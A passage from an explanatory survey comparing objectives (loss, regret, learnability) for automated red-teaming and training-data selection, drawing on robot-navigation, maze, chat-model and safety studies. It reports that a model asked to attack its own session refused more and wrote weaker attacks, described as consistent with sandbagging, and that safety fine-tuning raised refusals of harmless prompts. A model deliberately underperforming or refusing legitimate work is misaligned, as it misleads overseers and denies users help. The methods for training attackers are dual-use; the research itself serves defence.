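The attacker has to succeed occasionally against the next target before training on it begins. Yin, Jin and colleagues checked this by freezing the attacker and testing it on the next target, Terra. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it failed in all 1,800 attempts. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, or about 34. Those successes covered only 11 of the 180 scenarios, but they were enough for training to raise its rate of success within ten attempts to 45% on the full benchmark.

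This approach needs suitable intermediate targets. Self-play may supply them automatically, because the defenders start out weaker and improve alongside the attacker, as GPT-Red's population of defenders did.

### What a zero success rate can mean

The attacker trained directly against Luna had no successes because it had never received a useful reward to learn from. The staged attacker later succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of scenarios, so a developer who had stopped after direct training could have wrongly concluded that Luna was immune.

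The same can happen with an untrained attacker. Yin, Jin and colleagues found that their original 4-billion-parameter model never succeeded against GPT-6-Luna, a newer target. The version trained up to Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of scenarios, although it had never trained against that target.

Weak tests have misled researchers about many defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks that were adapted to each defence and used much more computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a guard that cut a fixed attack's success rate to nearly zero but failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker could adapt.

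The attacker's general ability matters too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a general knowledge and reasoning test. A falling success rate against newer models may therefore mean only that they have become more capable than the attacker. But these attackers did not learn from rewards, and the results on Luna and Terra show that a small attacker can beat far more capable targets after suitable training.

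Even a large number of failed attempts doesn't rule out a small risk. If the 1,800 failed attempts against Terra were independent and equally likely to succeed, a true success rate of 0.17% would still produce no successes in about 5% of such tests. At that rate, a million attempts would produce about 1,700 successes. The attempts covered only 180 scenarios, so the risk in other scenarios is even less certain.

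A zero success rate is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attacker can beat a target that is only slightly less robust. Beating a much weaker model is little evidence, as the GPT-4o-mini result shows. A developer with access to the target's weights could make copies with progressively more of the safety training restored and find where the attacker stops succeeding. If the attacker beats the last copy but still fails against the original after more training, robustness is a more likely explanation. The developer should also report how many training groups contained both successes and failures, because an attacker that saw no such groups had no chance to learn from success.

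### Using the target as its own attacker

When an attack fails, a critic's written explanation of what went wrong can give the attacker more to learn from than a reward of zero. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether the target itself should act as the attacker or the critic.

They tested agents in simulated workplaces, such as telecoms and customer-service systems, and checked whether each attack had produced the forbidden change. The target, critic and attacker always used the same underlying model. They varied whether the criticism and the next attack came from the target's own session, which still contained the failed attempt, or from a separate one.

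| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

The target's session worked better as the critic, probably because it contained the instructions, tool results and reasoning behind the failure. When the team removed the reasoning, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often.

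The same session performed poorly as an attacker. Refusals rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks when it had to write the next attack as well as explain the last failure. Refusals explain only part of the decline in attack success. In one software setup, GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of tasks, but success with direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%, so the attacks it did write were evidently weaker. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging but do not claim to know the model's motive.

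A developer who asks a model to attack itself may therefore record a low success rate because the model declined to attack or attacked badly. This effect varies between models. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, moving the attacker's job to a separate session raised the success rate by 2.4 to 10.6 points, compared with 17 in the main experiment. Counting the attacker's refusals separately from the target's successful resistance would show how often the model declined to attack, but not how often it attacked badly.

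## Experiments that compare the objectives directly

Few experiments keep a search the same and change only its objective. The closest ones come from outside safety research. One trained simulated robots to navigate, one trained a chat model to give better answers, and one trained agents in mazes that can teach them the wrong goal. All three measured how well the agent or model performed after training, so they apply most directly to developers who want training data.

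### Simulated robots

Rutherford and colleagues studied how methods that aim to maximise regret choose practice levels. In JaxNav, the study's main environment, a simulated robot has to cross a map 11 metres square without hitting anything. Its laser detects walls up to 6 metres away, so the robot usually sees only part of the map.

They tested one trained robot on 2,500 levels, with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On each level they compared the robot's success rate with positive value loss and MaxMC, the two estimates of regret that rely on a value function. True regret on a solvable level falls as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly, so it tended to favour levels the robot could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often scored as high as half-learned ones.

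In the simple case worked out earlier, these estimates would have tracked loss and learnability if the value function had been accurate. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that it was inaccurate, because a robot with such a limited view can't easily predict how well it will do.

Poor estimates led to poor choices of training levels. The table shows the levels each method selected, averaged over training. Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores levels with high scores and replays them, and ACCEL also edits them.

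| How the method chose levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| At random | 0.01 | 69% |
| By learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

Each method trained its own robot, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the robots had already mastered most of the levels chosen by estimated regret, and those levels were hardly more learnable than random ones.

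The last row comes from the team's own method, Sampling for Learnability, which LILO later resembled. In JaxNav it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current robot on each level for 2,000 time steps, starting again whenever an attempt ends, and record its success rate *p*.
3. Score each level by *p*(1 − *p*) and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
4. Train on those levels for 50 updates, then go back to step 1.

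In the grid mazes that the team also tested, half of each training batch consisted of new random levels.

### Measuring the worst levels

Researchers usually test such agents on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues argue that these are arbitrary and don't show whether an agent copes with its worst cases. They propose a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over the worst outcomes. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels and let the agent attempt each one ten times. They then rerun the agent on the α% of levels with the lowest success rates and report its average success rate in the new attempts. When α is 100, this is the average over all levels.

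The new attempts are necessary because some levels look bad only by chance. For example, if an agent had an 80% chance of passing every level and attempted each of 10,000 levels ten times, the 100 worst-looking levels would have an average success rate of about 43%. New attempts at those levels would average 80%, the true rate. A red team that reports its most successful prompts faces the same problem and can correct it by testing those prompts again.

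By this measure, Sampling for Learnability beat random training, PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav for a wide range of α, although all the methods had similar averages over the full set of levels. It also beat the other methods on the worst levels of Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, although most methods did about equally well on mazes designed by people. In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change from task to task, it beat PLR and random training.

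The extra attempts in step 2 take time, so the team gave Sampling for Learnability fewer training updates in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid to keep the total time equal. But in a version of JaxNav with four robots, every method got the same number of updates, and a run took about 25 hours with Sampling for Learnability and 18 with ACCEL. Some of Sampling for Learnability's lead in that test may come from the extra computation. More careful tuning probably does not explain its advantage in JaxNav, because the team used fewer tuning runs for it (60) than for PLR (90) or ACCEL (270).

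### Failure rate with and without a filter

The most relevant result for red-teaming comes from Perfect Regret, a comparison method that follows the same procedure as Sampling for Learnability but scores each level by its failure rate, 1 − *p*, and considers only solvable levels. JaxNav is deterministic, so the achievable success rate on a solvable level is 1, and loss equals regret. In the single-robot tests, Perfect Regret was the only method to match Sampling for Learnability on both the worst random levels and the hand-designed ones.

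Rutherford and colleagues also tried the failure rate without the filter. It did poorly because it prioritised levels that nobody could solve. The scoring formula was the same in both cases, so removing those levels was enough to turn a bad objective into one of the best. The paper reports the failure in a single sentence without figures, so the size of the difference is unknown.

A filter like this is hard to apply to open-ended prompts. A cheaper substitute is to drop every level that the agent has never solved. The team tested several scoring rules that give zero to levels the agent always fails or always passes, and differ only on the rest:

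| Score for levels solved sometimes | Result in JaxNav | Result in XLand-Minigrid |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(1 − *p*) | Among the best | Best |
| Falls as *p* rises, like loss | About as good as *p*(1 − *p*) | Struggled |
| The same for every level | Worse than *p*(1 − *p*), better than PLR and ACCEL | Worse than *p*(1 − *p*), better than PLR |
| Rises with *p* | Much worse | Closest to *p*(1 − *p*) |

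Removing the hopeless and the mastered levels therefore explains part of the benefit, but the ranking of the remaining levels also matters. The rule that resembles loss, which is close to the reward *Absolute Zero* gives its question-writer, had mixed results. These suggest that *p*(1 − *p*) is the safer choice when a developer knows little about the task. The exact position of the peak seems to matter less. When the team moved it in JaxNav, a peak at a success rate of 0.6 worked best and one at 0.99 worked badly.

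PLR and ACCEL also performed better with learnability as the scoring rule than with MaxMC. This supports the team's claim that the scoring rule had limited those methods more than the rest of the algorithm had.

These experiments favour learnability in several ways. Every level has a clear pass or fail and no randomness, so none can resemble the coin-flip prompt. Attempts are also very quick to run. In Minigrid, the simulator ran up to 25,000 levels in parallel, and finding learnable levels added 2.2 seconds to an iteration of about 38 seconds. There is no comparable way to speed up a language model's answers to thousands of extra prompts.

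### Prompts for training a chat model

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues compared selection rules on a language model in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024). Their method, eva, alternates between a creator, which makes new training prompts, and a solver, which learns to answer them. The solver was Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and the aim was to make its answers more helpful.

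The comparison used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Gemma first went through a round of DPO on 10,000 prompts. The team then ran one round of eva:

1. The solver writes six responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A selection rule turns the six scores into a weight for the prompt, and the software draws a quarter of the prompts, favouring those with high weights.
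3. A language model rewrites the chosen prompts into new ones, for example by adding constraints or changing the subject.
4. The solver trains on a mixture of 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones, using its highest- and lowest-scoring response to each as the pair.

The versions in the table differ only in the selection rule in step 2. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user prompts, and its score is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred Gemma's answer to an older GPT-4 model's. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

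| Prompts favoured | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| None (uniform) | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| Lowest mean reward | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Highest mean reward | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| Highest reward variance | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| Largest gap between best and mean | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Largest gap between best and worst | 60.1% | 55.4% |
| Smallest gap between best and worst | 52.3% | 53.8% |

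The rule that favours prompts with the lowest mean reward is closest to maximising loss, because it selects prompts on which the solver does badly. The rule that favours the largest gap between the best and mean reward is closest to maximising regret, and this gap is the multi-sample estimate described earlier. On Arena-Hard, the regret-like rule scores 3.3 points higher than the loss-like rule, which scores slightly lower than uniform selection.

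Ye and colleagues present the last row as a test of favouring examples with high loss. They mean the DPO loss, which tends to be high when the two responses in a pair are hard to tell apart. This rule would give a high weight to a prompt on which all six responses are excellent, even though the solver doesn't fail there. The poor result suggests that pairs of similar responses make bad training data for DPO, but it is weak evidence about an attacker that looks for failures.

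Selection also explains only part of the improvement. A second round with uniformly chosen, rewritten prompts raised the Arena-Hard score by 5.9 points, and favouring prompts with the largest gap added another 2.6. Selecting prompts by the same gap without rewriting them reached 55.3%, below uniform selection with rewriting. The average length of Gemma's answers also rose, from 651 after the first round to 733. On AlpacaEval with length correction, the default rule scored only 0.3 points higher than no second round.

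### Why variance did worse than uniform selection

With pass-or-fail scoring, the variance of the reward is the same as learnability. In eva, selecting prompts by reward variance scored 2.7 points lower on Arena-Hard than uniform selection, which therefore seems to contradict the robot experiments.

Ye and colleagues offer several explanations. Most prompts had a low variance, while the gap between the best and worst responses was spread more evenly. Two prompts can also have the same variance but different gaps. Finally, DPO trains on the best and worst responses, so the gap measures the contrast that training uses.

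The last explanation is plausible, but the others are weaker than they seem. If the best and worst of six scores differ by *R*, their standard deviation must be between 0.29*R* and 0.5*R*. It is lowest when the other four scores are exactly halfway between the best and worst, and highest when three scores are at each end. Rules based on variance and on the gap should therefore agree about most pairs of prompts whose gaps differ a lot. Ye and colleagues report that variance and the gap were only weakly correlated, which is surprising if both came from the same six scores.

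Squaring the gaps may have contributed. When one prompt's gap is twice another's, the gap rule gives it about twice the weight, and the variance rule gives it about four times the weight. Weighting by variance therefore concentrates the draw on fewer prompts, some of which may have large gaps only because the reward model made a mistake. But concentration alone doesn't seem to do much harm. When the team took just the prompts with the largest gaps, the Arena-Hard score was 59.5%, almost as high as with the weighted draw.

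The difference could also be due to chance. Ye and colleagues report one score per rule, with no spread across training runs, and list a single random seed. With 500 test prompts, a win rate near 57% has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the prompts are independent. Comparing two models on the same prompts usually gives a smaller error, but separate training runs add variation. The 7.8-point difference between the largest-gap and smallest-gap rules probably reflects a real effect. The 2.7-point difference between uniform selection and variance may not, and on AlpacaEval variance instead leads by 1.2 points.

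The two studies' different scoring and training methods are also a reason to expect different results. If responses can only pass or fail, the gap between the best and worst is 1 when results are mixed and 0 otherwise. The gap rule then gives every partly solved level the same score, and a rule that did this in the robot experiments performed worse than *p*(1 − *p*). The gap carries more information in eva, which uses finely graded rewards and trains on the best and worst responses. The best rule therefore seems to depend on how the judge scores responses and how the model learns from them.

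### Mazes that can teach the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend. In one of the mazes mentioned earlier, a mouse that always runs to the cheese's usual corner gets almost as much reward during training as one that looks for the cheese. The two behave differently only in the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

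The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training can end with any policy whose average is within ε of the best possible. If at most a fraction ε of the training levels are revealing, training can end with a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal.

The proof is that a policy pursuing the wrong goal loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average loss is at most the share of revealing levels. If one training level in 1,000 is revealing and the tolerance ε is 0.01, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, well within the tolerance. If 90% of levels are revealing after deployment and the mouse loses more than 0.5 on each, its average loss rises above 0.45. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often training will produce such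 a policy.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in training.

The agent in this theorem sees the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level, and the lowest possible largest regret is zero. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of zero, its regret is at most ε on each level, and so is its average regret over any mixture of levels.

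In the first theorem, ε limits the average shortfall, while in the second it limits the shortfall on the worst level, which is much harder to achieve. The second theorem also assumes that the adversary can produce the revealing levels and that the reward is correct on them. When the agent can't see everything it needs, a weaker version of the guarantee holds that allows for regret no policy can avoid. This allowance would often be necessary for language models because of ambiguous requests.

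### What happened in the mazes

The experiments compared training on random levels with training on levels chosen by PLR and ACCEL, which used estimates of regret. The team varied the share of revealing levels from none to all and then tested every agent on 256 revealing levels.

With random training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner maze unless about 10% of the levels were revealing. With every regret-based method, it learned the right goal when 1% were revealing, and with some methods it did so at lower shares. In a second maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, random training needed about 1% revealing levels. The agents that failed were still competent, since they did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish on revealing ones.

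In most cases the regret-based methods worked by returning to revealing levels more often than random sampling would. In the cheese mazes, a regret-based run took about 80 minutes and a random one about 40, because the regret-based methods also had to test levels that they did not train on. But longer random training did not close the gap in the dish maze. When revealing levels were very rare, agents trained on random levels for 1.5 billion steps still learned the wrong goal more often than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

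Selection alone can't help if no revealing level ever turns up. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy and vary a revealing level but could not create one. When edits could also move the cheese to a random position, ACCEL could fill its store with revealing levels even if the original training levels contained none. Similarly, a red team needs an attacker that can write unusual prompts, because an objective can rank only the prompts the attacker produces.

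The results also depended on the estimate of achievable performance, as ACCEL's failure with the best-so-far estimate in the keys-and-chests maze showed.

### Maximin in the same mazes

An appendix comes close to comparing loss and regret directly. The team kept PLR and ACCEL but replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's average score, so the methods searched for levels on which the agent scored worst, as a loss-maximising attacker does.

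Agents trained this way did badly on revealing levels and even on ordinary ones. In most versions of the corner maze experiment, about 80% of the levels the search stored had no route to the cheese, compared with at most about 18% of levels drawn at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think training failed mainly because the search found levels on which the agent never earned reward, so it had nothing to learn from.

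They also prove that a maximin policy can do badly on a level if the best achievable score on some other level is low. For example, if one maze is unsolvable, every policy has a worst score of 0, so all policies are equally good by the maximin rule, including one that ignores the cheese.

Filtering out unsolvable mazes would probably have prevented much of this failure, although the team did not test this. Exact regret also gives high scores to solvable mazes that the agent always fails, and training on it worked well. In the robot experiments, the failure rate became a good objective once the unsolvable levels were removed. In both studies, including impossible cases seems to cause the damage, while favouring difficult ones seems to do little harm by itself.

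### The missing comparison in safety

No published study appears to have compared loss and regret in safety red-teaming of language models using the same attacker, target and computing budget. Safety self-play systems, including those of Wang, Wang and colleagues and of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, have mostly rewarded the attacker when the defender fails, without estimating how well the defender could have responded. Ye and colleagues contrast eva with an attack game that uses the maximin objective, but they do not compare the two experimentally.

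The nearest safety experiment, in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026), compares difficult prompts with random ones. The team collected 64 responses from a Llama model to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts, and three safety classifiers voted on each response. They discarded prompts on which the model always failed or never failed, and ranked the rest by how often it failed. They then trained the model on either the hardest half or a random half, teaching it to imitate one of its own safe responses to each prompt. The rest of the training data was an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, each paired with a helpful response.

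| Model and training prompts | Attack success | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Training on the hardest prompts made both models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model trained on hard prompts learns to refuse anything that looks like an attack, while one trained on the broader random half learns finer distinctions. When the harmless prompts were left out, the choice of half made little difference to safety. Attack success on the smaller model was about 1% with either half, and refusals of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts reached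 90% or more. The paper lists one random seed, so the experiment needs repeating to confirm the gaps of about three points in attack success.

This experiment can't distinguish between the three objectives, because they would have chosen nearly the same prompts. On the 8B model, the lowest failure rate in the hardest half was about 9%, and only 115 of its 1,194 prompts had a failure rate of 80% or more. Learnability is the same at a failure rate of 9% as at 91%, so ranking by learnability would have kept at least 90% of the hardest half. Regret would have kept all of it if a safe response gets the maximum score, since the model had given at least one safe response to every prompt.

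The 8B model failed all 64 times on only 5 of the 5,000 prompts, and the 3B model on only 8; these were among the discarded prompts. Impossible cases, which made maximin fail in the mazes, were therefore very rare in this set of plainly harmful requests. Even these few prompts were probably not impossible, since the model could have refused them.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of training instead. They started with models stripped of their safety training and measured difficulty by whether a model's own response was closer to a safe response or an unsafe one. Their method introduces easy examples first and updates the reference model that DPO uses to limit how far training can move the model. Compared with standard DPO, it lowered attack success by an average of 16.5 percentage points across five attacks, three model families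 and three training runs, with almost no over-refusal. This is a reason to doubt that the hardest prompts should always come first, but the method changed more than the order of examples, and no attacker chose prompts by loss or regret.

The three main studies apply to safety to different degrees. The robot experiments give good reason to check whether an estimate of regret tracks regret before relying on it, and a red team could do this on prompts with known solutions. The advantage of learnability in navigation transfers less well, because language-model judges make mistakes and many prompts have no clear pass or fail. The eva experiments are closer to the safety setting because they used a language model and a graded judge, but most of the rules differed so little that repeated runs are needed to compare them. The mazes best match the concerns of a developer worried about rare failures,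 though the strongest results there used exact achievable scores, which nobody has for open-ended prompts.

The case against loss is also weaker for some safety tests than the maze results suggest, because loss and regret agree on any prompt where a refusal earns the maximum score. An experiment on such prompts would find no difference between the two objectives. A useful comparison would need prompts whose best achievable score varies, such as agent tasks that an attack can make impossible to finish.

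## Which objective suits which purpose

Without a direct comparison of the two objectives, the best guide to choosing one is how the developer will use the failures. A failure that is useless as training data may still be a good reason not to release a model.

### Deciding whether to release a model

Shah and colleagues propose that developers justify a deployment with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Red-teaming contributes by testing whether the safeguards are good enough. The argument has to cover failures that no model could have avoided, because they do just as much harm as avoidable ones.

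This calls for loss weighted by severity. If s(x, y) is the harm that response y to prompt x would cause, the attacker should look for prompts with a high value of

E[s(x, y)],

the average over the target's responses. With pass-or-fail scoring and the same severity s(x) for every failure on a prompt, this is s(x)(1 − *p*).

Suppose an agent running a cooling plant causes an accident 2% of the time when two sensors disagree, and no available model does better. The loss is 0.02 and the regret is zero. On another prompt, the agent writes a rude status report half the time, while the reference policy never does, so the regret is 0.5. If an accident is 1,000 times as severe as a rude report, the severity-weighted loss is 20 for the accident and 0.5 for the report. Ranking by regret instead puts the rude report first, even if regret is multiplied by severity, because the accident's regret is still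 zero. The developer may be unable to train the accidents away, but can have a person decide what to do when the sensors disagree, or keep the agent out of cooling plants.

The difference between the two objectives will rarely matter for a chatbot, since it can usually refuse a dangerous request, but an agent may not be able to. Shah and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where blocking the dangerous action isn't enough because something still has to steer the car.

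The objective should also give little reward for finding many trivial failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an objective under which a method does not succeed if it samples widely but finds only minor failures.

Testing each prompt once can miss severe failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the most likely word at each step, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% had drawn at least one. Some of these may be mistakes by the judge that classified the responses, since wrongly flagging one response in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63% even if none were harmful. But the same judge flagged responses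 to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo 3 7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the Llama result.

### Forecasting harm in use

A forecast also has to take account of how often each prompt occurs. If a fraction f(x) of queries consist of prompt x, the expected harm from n queries is

n · Σ f(x) s(x) (1 − *p*(x)).

If a model always fails on a prompt that turns up once in a billion queries, that prompt causes an average of 0.001 failures per million queries. A prompt that makes up one query in a thousand causes ten, even if the model fails on it only 1% of the time. An attacker that maximises loss selects the first prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* warns that optimising can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

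The method in that paper draws test prompts at random from the same source as the later queries. For each prompt it estimates *q*, the probability that a response shows the bad behaviour. This equals the loss if the judge fails exactly those responses. Let Q(n) be the value of *q* that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers found that −log Q(n) often shrinks as a power of n, a pattern that extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, allows. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

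Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a *q* above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a *q* above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast for larger numbers:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
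| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The real method fits a line to the ten riskiest prompts rather than to two. The team tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the team used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest *q* among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which assumes the scores follow a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

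Low risks also add up. The chance of at least one bad response to n queries is

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. Forecasts of this combined risk based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for a bell-curve method.

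Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful response by importance sampling. They alter the target's internal activity so that harmful responses become more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by

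P(response | target) / P(response | altered model).

If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the target, it counts as a thousandth of a response. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and about 500 responses were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the target's weights.

Angell and colleagues also had a model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it a more effective attack. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rewording raised the estimated risk from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast therefore needs many wordings of each request. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst risks among the other 70%, though the random split probably put versions of the same request on both sides, which makes prediction easier.

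These forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. That may be roughly true for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds a rare prompt that works can send it repeatedly. Severity-weighted loss is therefore the safer objective for deliberate misuse, and f(x) should be used mainly to forecast accidental harm.

### Producing training data

Regret and learnability save the most effort when choosing prompts for training, because a prompt is worth training on only if the model improves as a result. For language models, the evidence that regret works better than loss is still limited and comes mainly from the eva comparison.

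The choice between learnability and regret depends on how the model will learn. Learnability suits a model that learns from its own attempts, as in GRPO. Regret is better if somebody can supply a good response to imitate, because it includes the prompts that the model always fails. Loss is enough for plainly harmful requests that the model can simply refuse.

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, gives some evidence that safety training also needs prompts of intermediate difficulty. When both models start untrained, the defender soon gets ahead, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Nearly all the defender's attempts then earn similar rewards, so it has little to learn from. The team therefore trained the attacker alone first. After training, disguised harmful prompts succeeded 21.8% of the time with this head start and 32.1% without it. Each figure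 is an average of three runs, and the runs without the head start had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Severity matters here too. Shah and colleagues suggest prioritising training data on which the model's behaviour is especially likely to be important. Multiplying regret by s(x) would do that, so a small improvement on a dangerous request could outrank a large one on a question of tone.

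### Comparing models

Suppose two models answer the same prompts and the developer measures both against the same reference. The difference in their regret on a prompt is

(U\* − U₁) − (U\* − U₂) = U₂ − U₁.

If all the models share the same reference, it cancels out, so average regret ranks them exactly as average loss does. The rankings can differ only if the reference differs between models, and then the regret ranking can be misleading. For example, one model might score 0.70 and reach 0.75 after more training, while another scores 0.85 and reaches 0.95. Measured against their own retrained versions, the first has a regret of 0.05 and the second 0.10, even though the second model is much better.

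The same problem arises when a reference changes over time. The AILuminate safety benchmark grades chatbots by how often their responses break its rules compared with a reference. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Good" if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Fair" if it has more. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its responses, a chatbot with a rate of 1.2% is "Good". If better small models lowered the reference to 0.5%, the same chatbot would drop to "Fair". Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives as fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

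Relative grades show whether a product has kept up with its competitors, but anyone who publishes them should also name the version of the reference and give the raw failure rate.

A fair comparison also needs a fixed number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One of them was less successful with a single attempt, but overtook the other by the fifteenth. The team predicts the share of requests with at least one success in N attempts from a smaller number n:

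S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α.

Here α depends on how the success rate varies between requests, and it is small when many requests almost never succeed. If two models have S(100) = 60%, but α is 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other, the formula predicts 84% and 68% at 1,000 attempts. In the team's tests, predictions of S(1,000) from 100 attempts were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

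### Combining objectives

A developer with more than one purpose can combine the objectives. The simplest combination is to maximise loss only on prompts that the reference policy can handle:

1 − *p* if *p*\* ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is a threshold such as 0.8. This resembles Perfect Regret, the comparison method that did so well in the robot experiments. The threshold has to be high enough to exclude guessing. If one success by the reference policy were sufficient, the coin-flip prompt would get through.

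Another option is to add a weighted regret term to the loss:

(1 − *p*) + λ(*p*\* − *p*).

Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change the ranking and gives

(1 − *p*) − [λ/(1 + λ)] · (1 − *p*\*).

The second term discounts failure that the reference policy couldn't have avoided either. The discount is half when λ = 1 and two thirds when λ = 2.

The developer can also keep two lists with separate budgets. One is for prompts that the target failed on every attempt, in order of *p*\*. The other is for prompts that it failed only sometimes, in order of *p*(1 − *p*). Applied to the five example prompts, the three schemes give:

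| Prompt | Loss if *p*\* ≥ 0.8 | Loss plus regret, λ = 2 | Separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: contradictory instructions | 0 | 1 | Always failed, 0 |
| B: solvable, always failed | 1 | 2.8 | Always failed, 0.9 |
| C: solvable, half failed | 0.5 | 1.4 | Sometimes failed, 0.25 |
| D: label is a coin flip | 0 | 0.5 | Sometimes failed, 0.25 |
| E: nearly mastered | 0.05 | 0.15 | Sometimes failed, 0.0475 |

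The threshold gives a clean list of things to fix, but it leaves out any prompt that nobody has shown to be solvable. It therefore works well for filtering training data but poorly for deciding whether to release a model.

Loss plus regret tolerates errors in estimating *p*\* better than regret alone does. If the developer wrongly estimated *p*\* for B as 0, B's score would fall from 2.8 to 1, level with A, whereas regret alone would drop B completely. The weight λ needs to be chosen with care, because C outranks A only if λ is above about 1.1. With a severity weight added, this objective is a reasonable choice for a team that wants one list for both repairs and release decisions.

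Separate budgets save computation. If the target always fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts, the developer has to estimate *p*\* for only those 100. Someone can then write a good response to B for the model to imitate, while C is used for reinforcement learning. D still ranks the same as C, so a person has to check the labels. The target will sometimes fail eight times in a row on a prompt like C, which puts the prompt on the wrong list, but the reference policy will probably still show that it is solvable.

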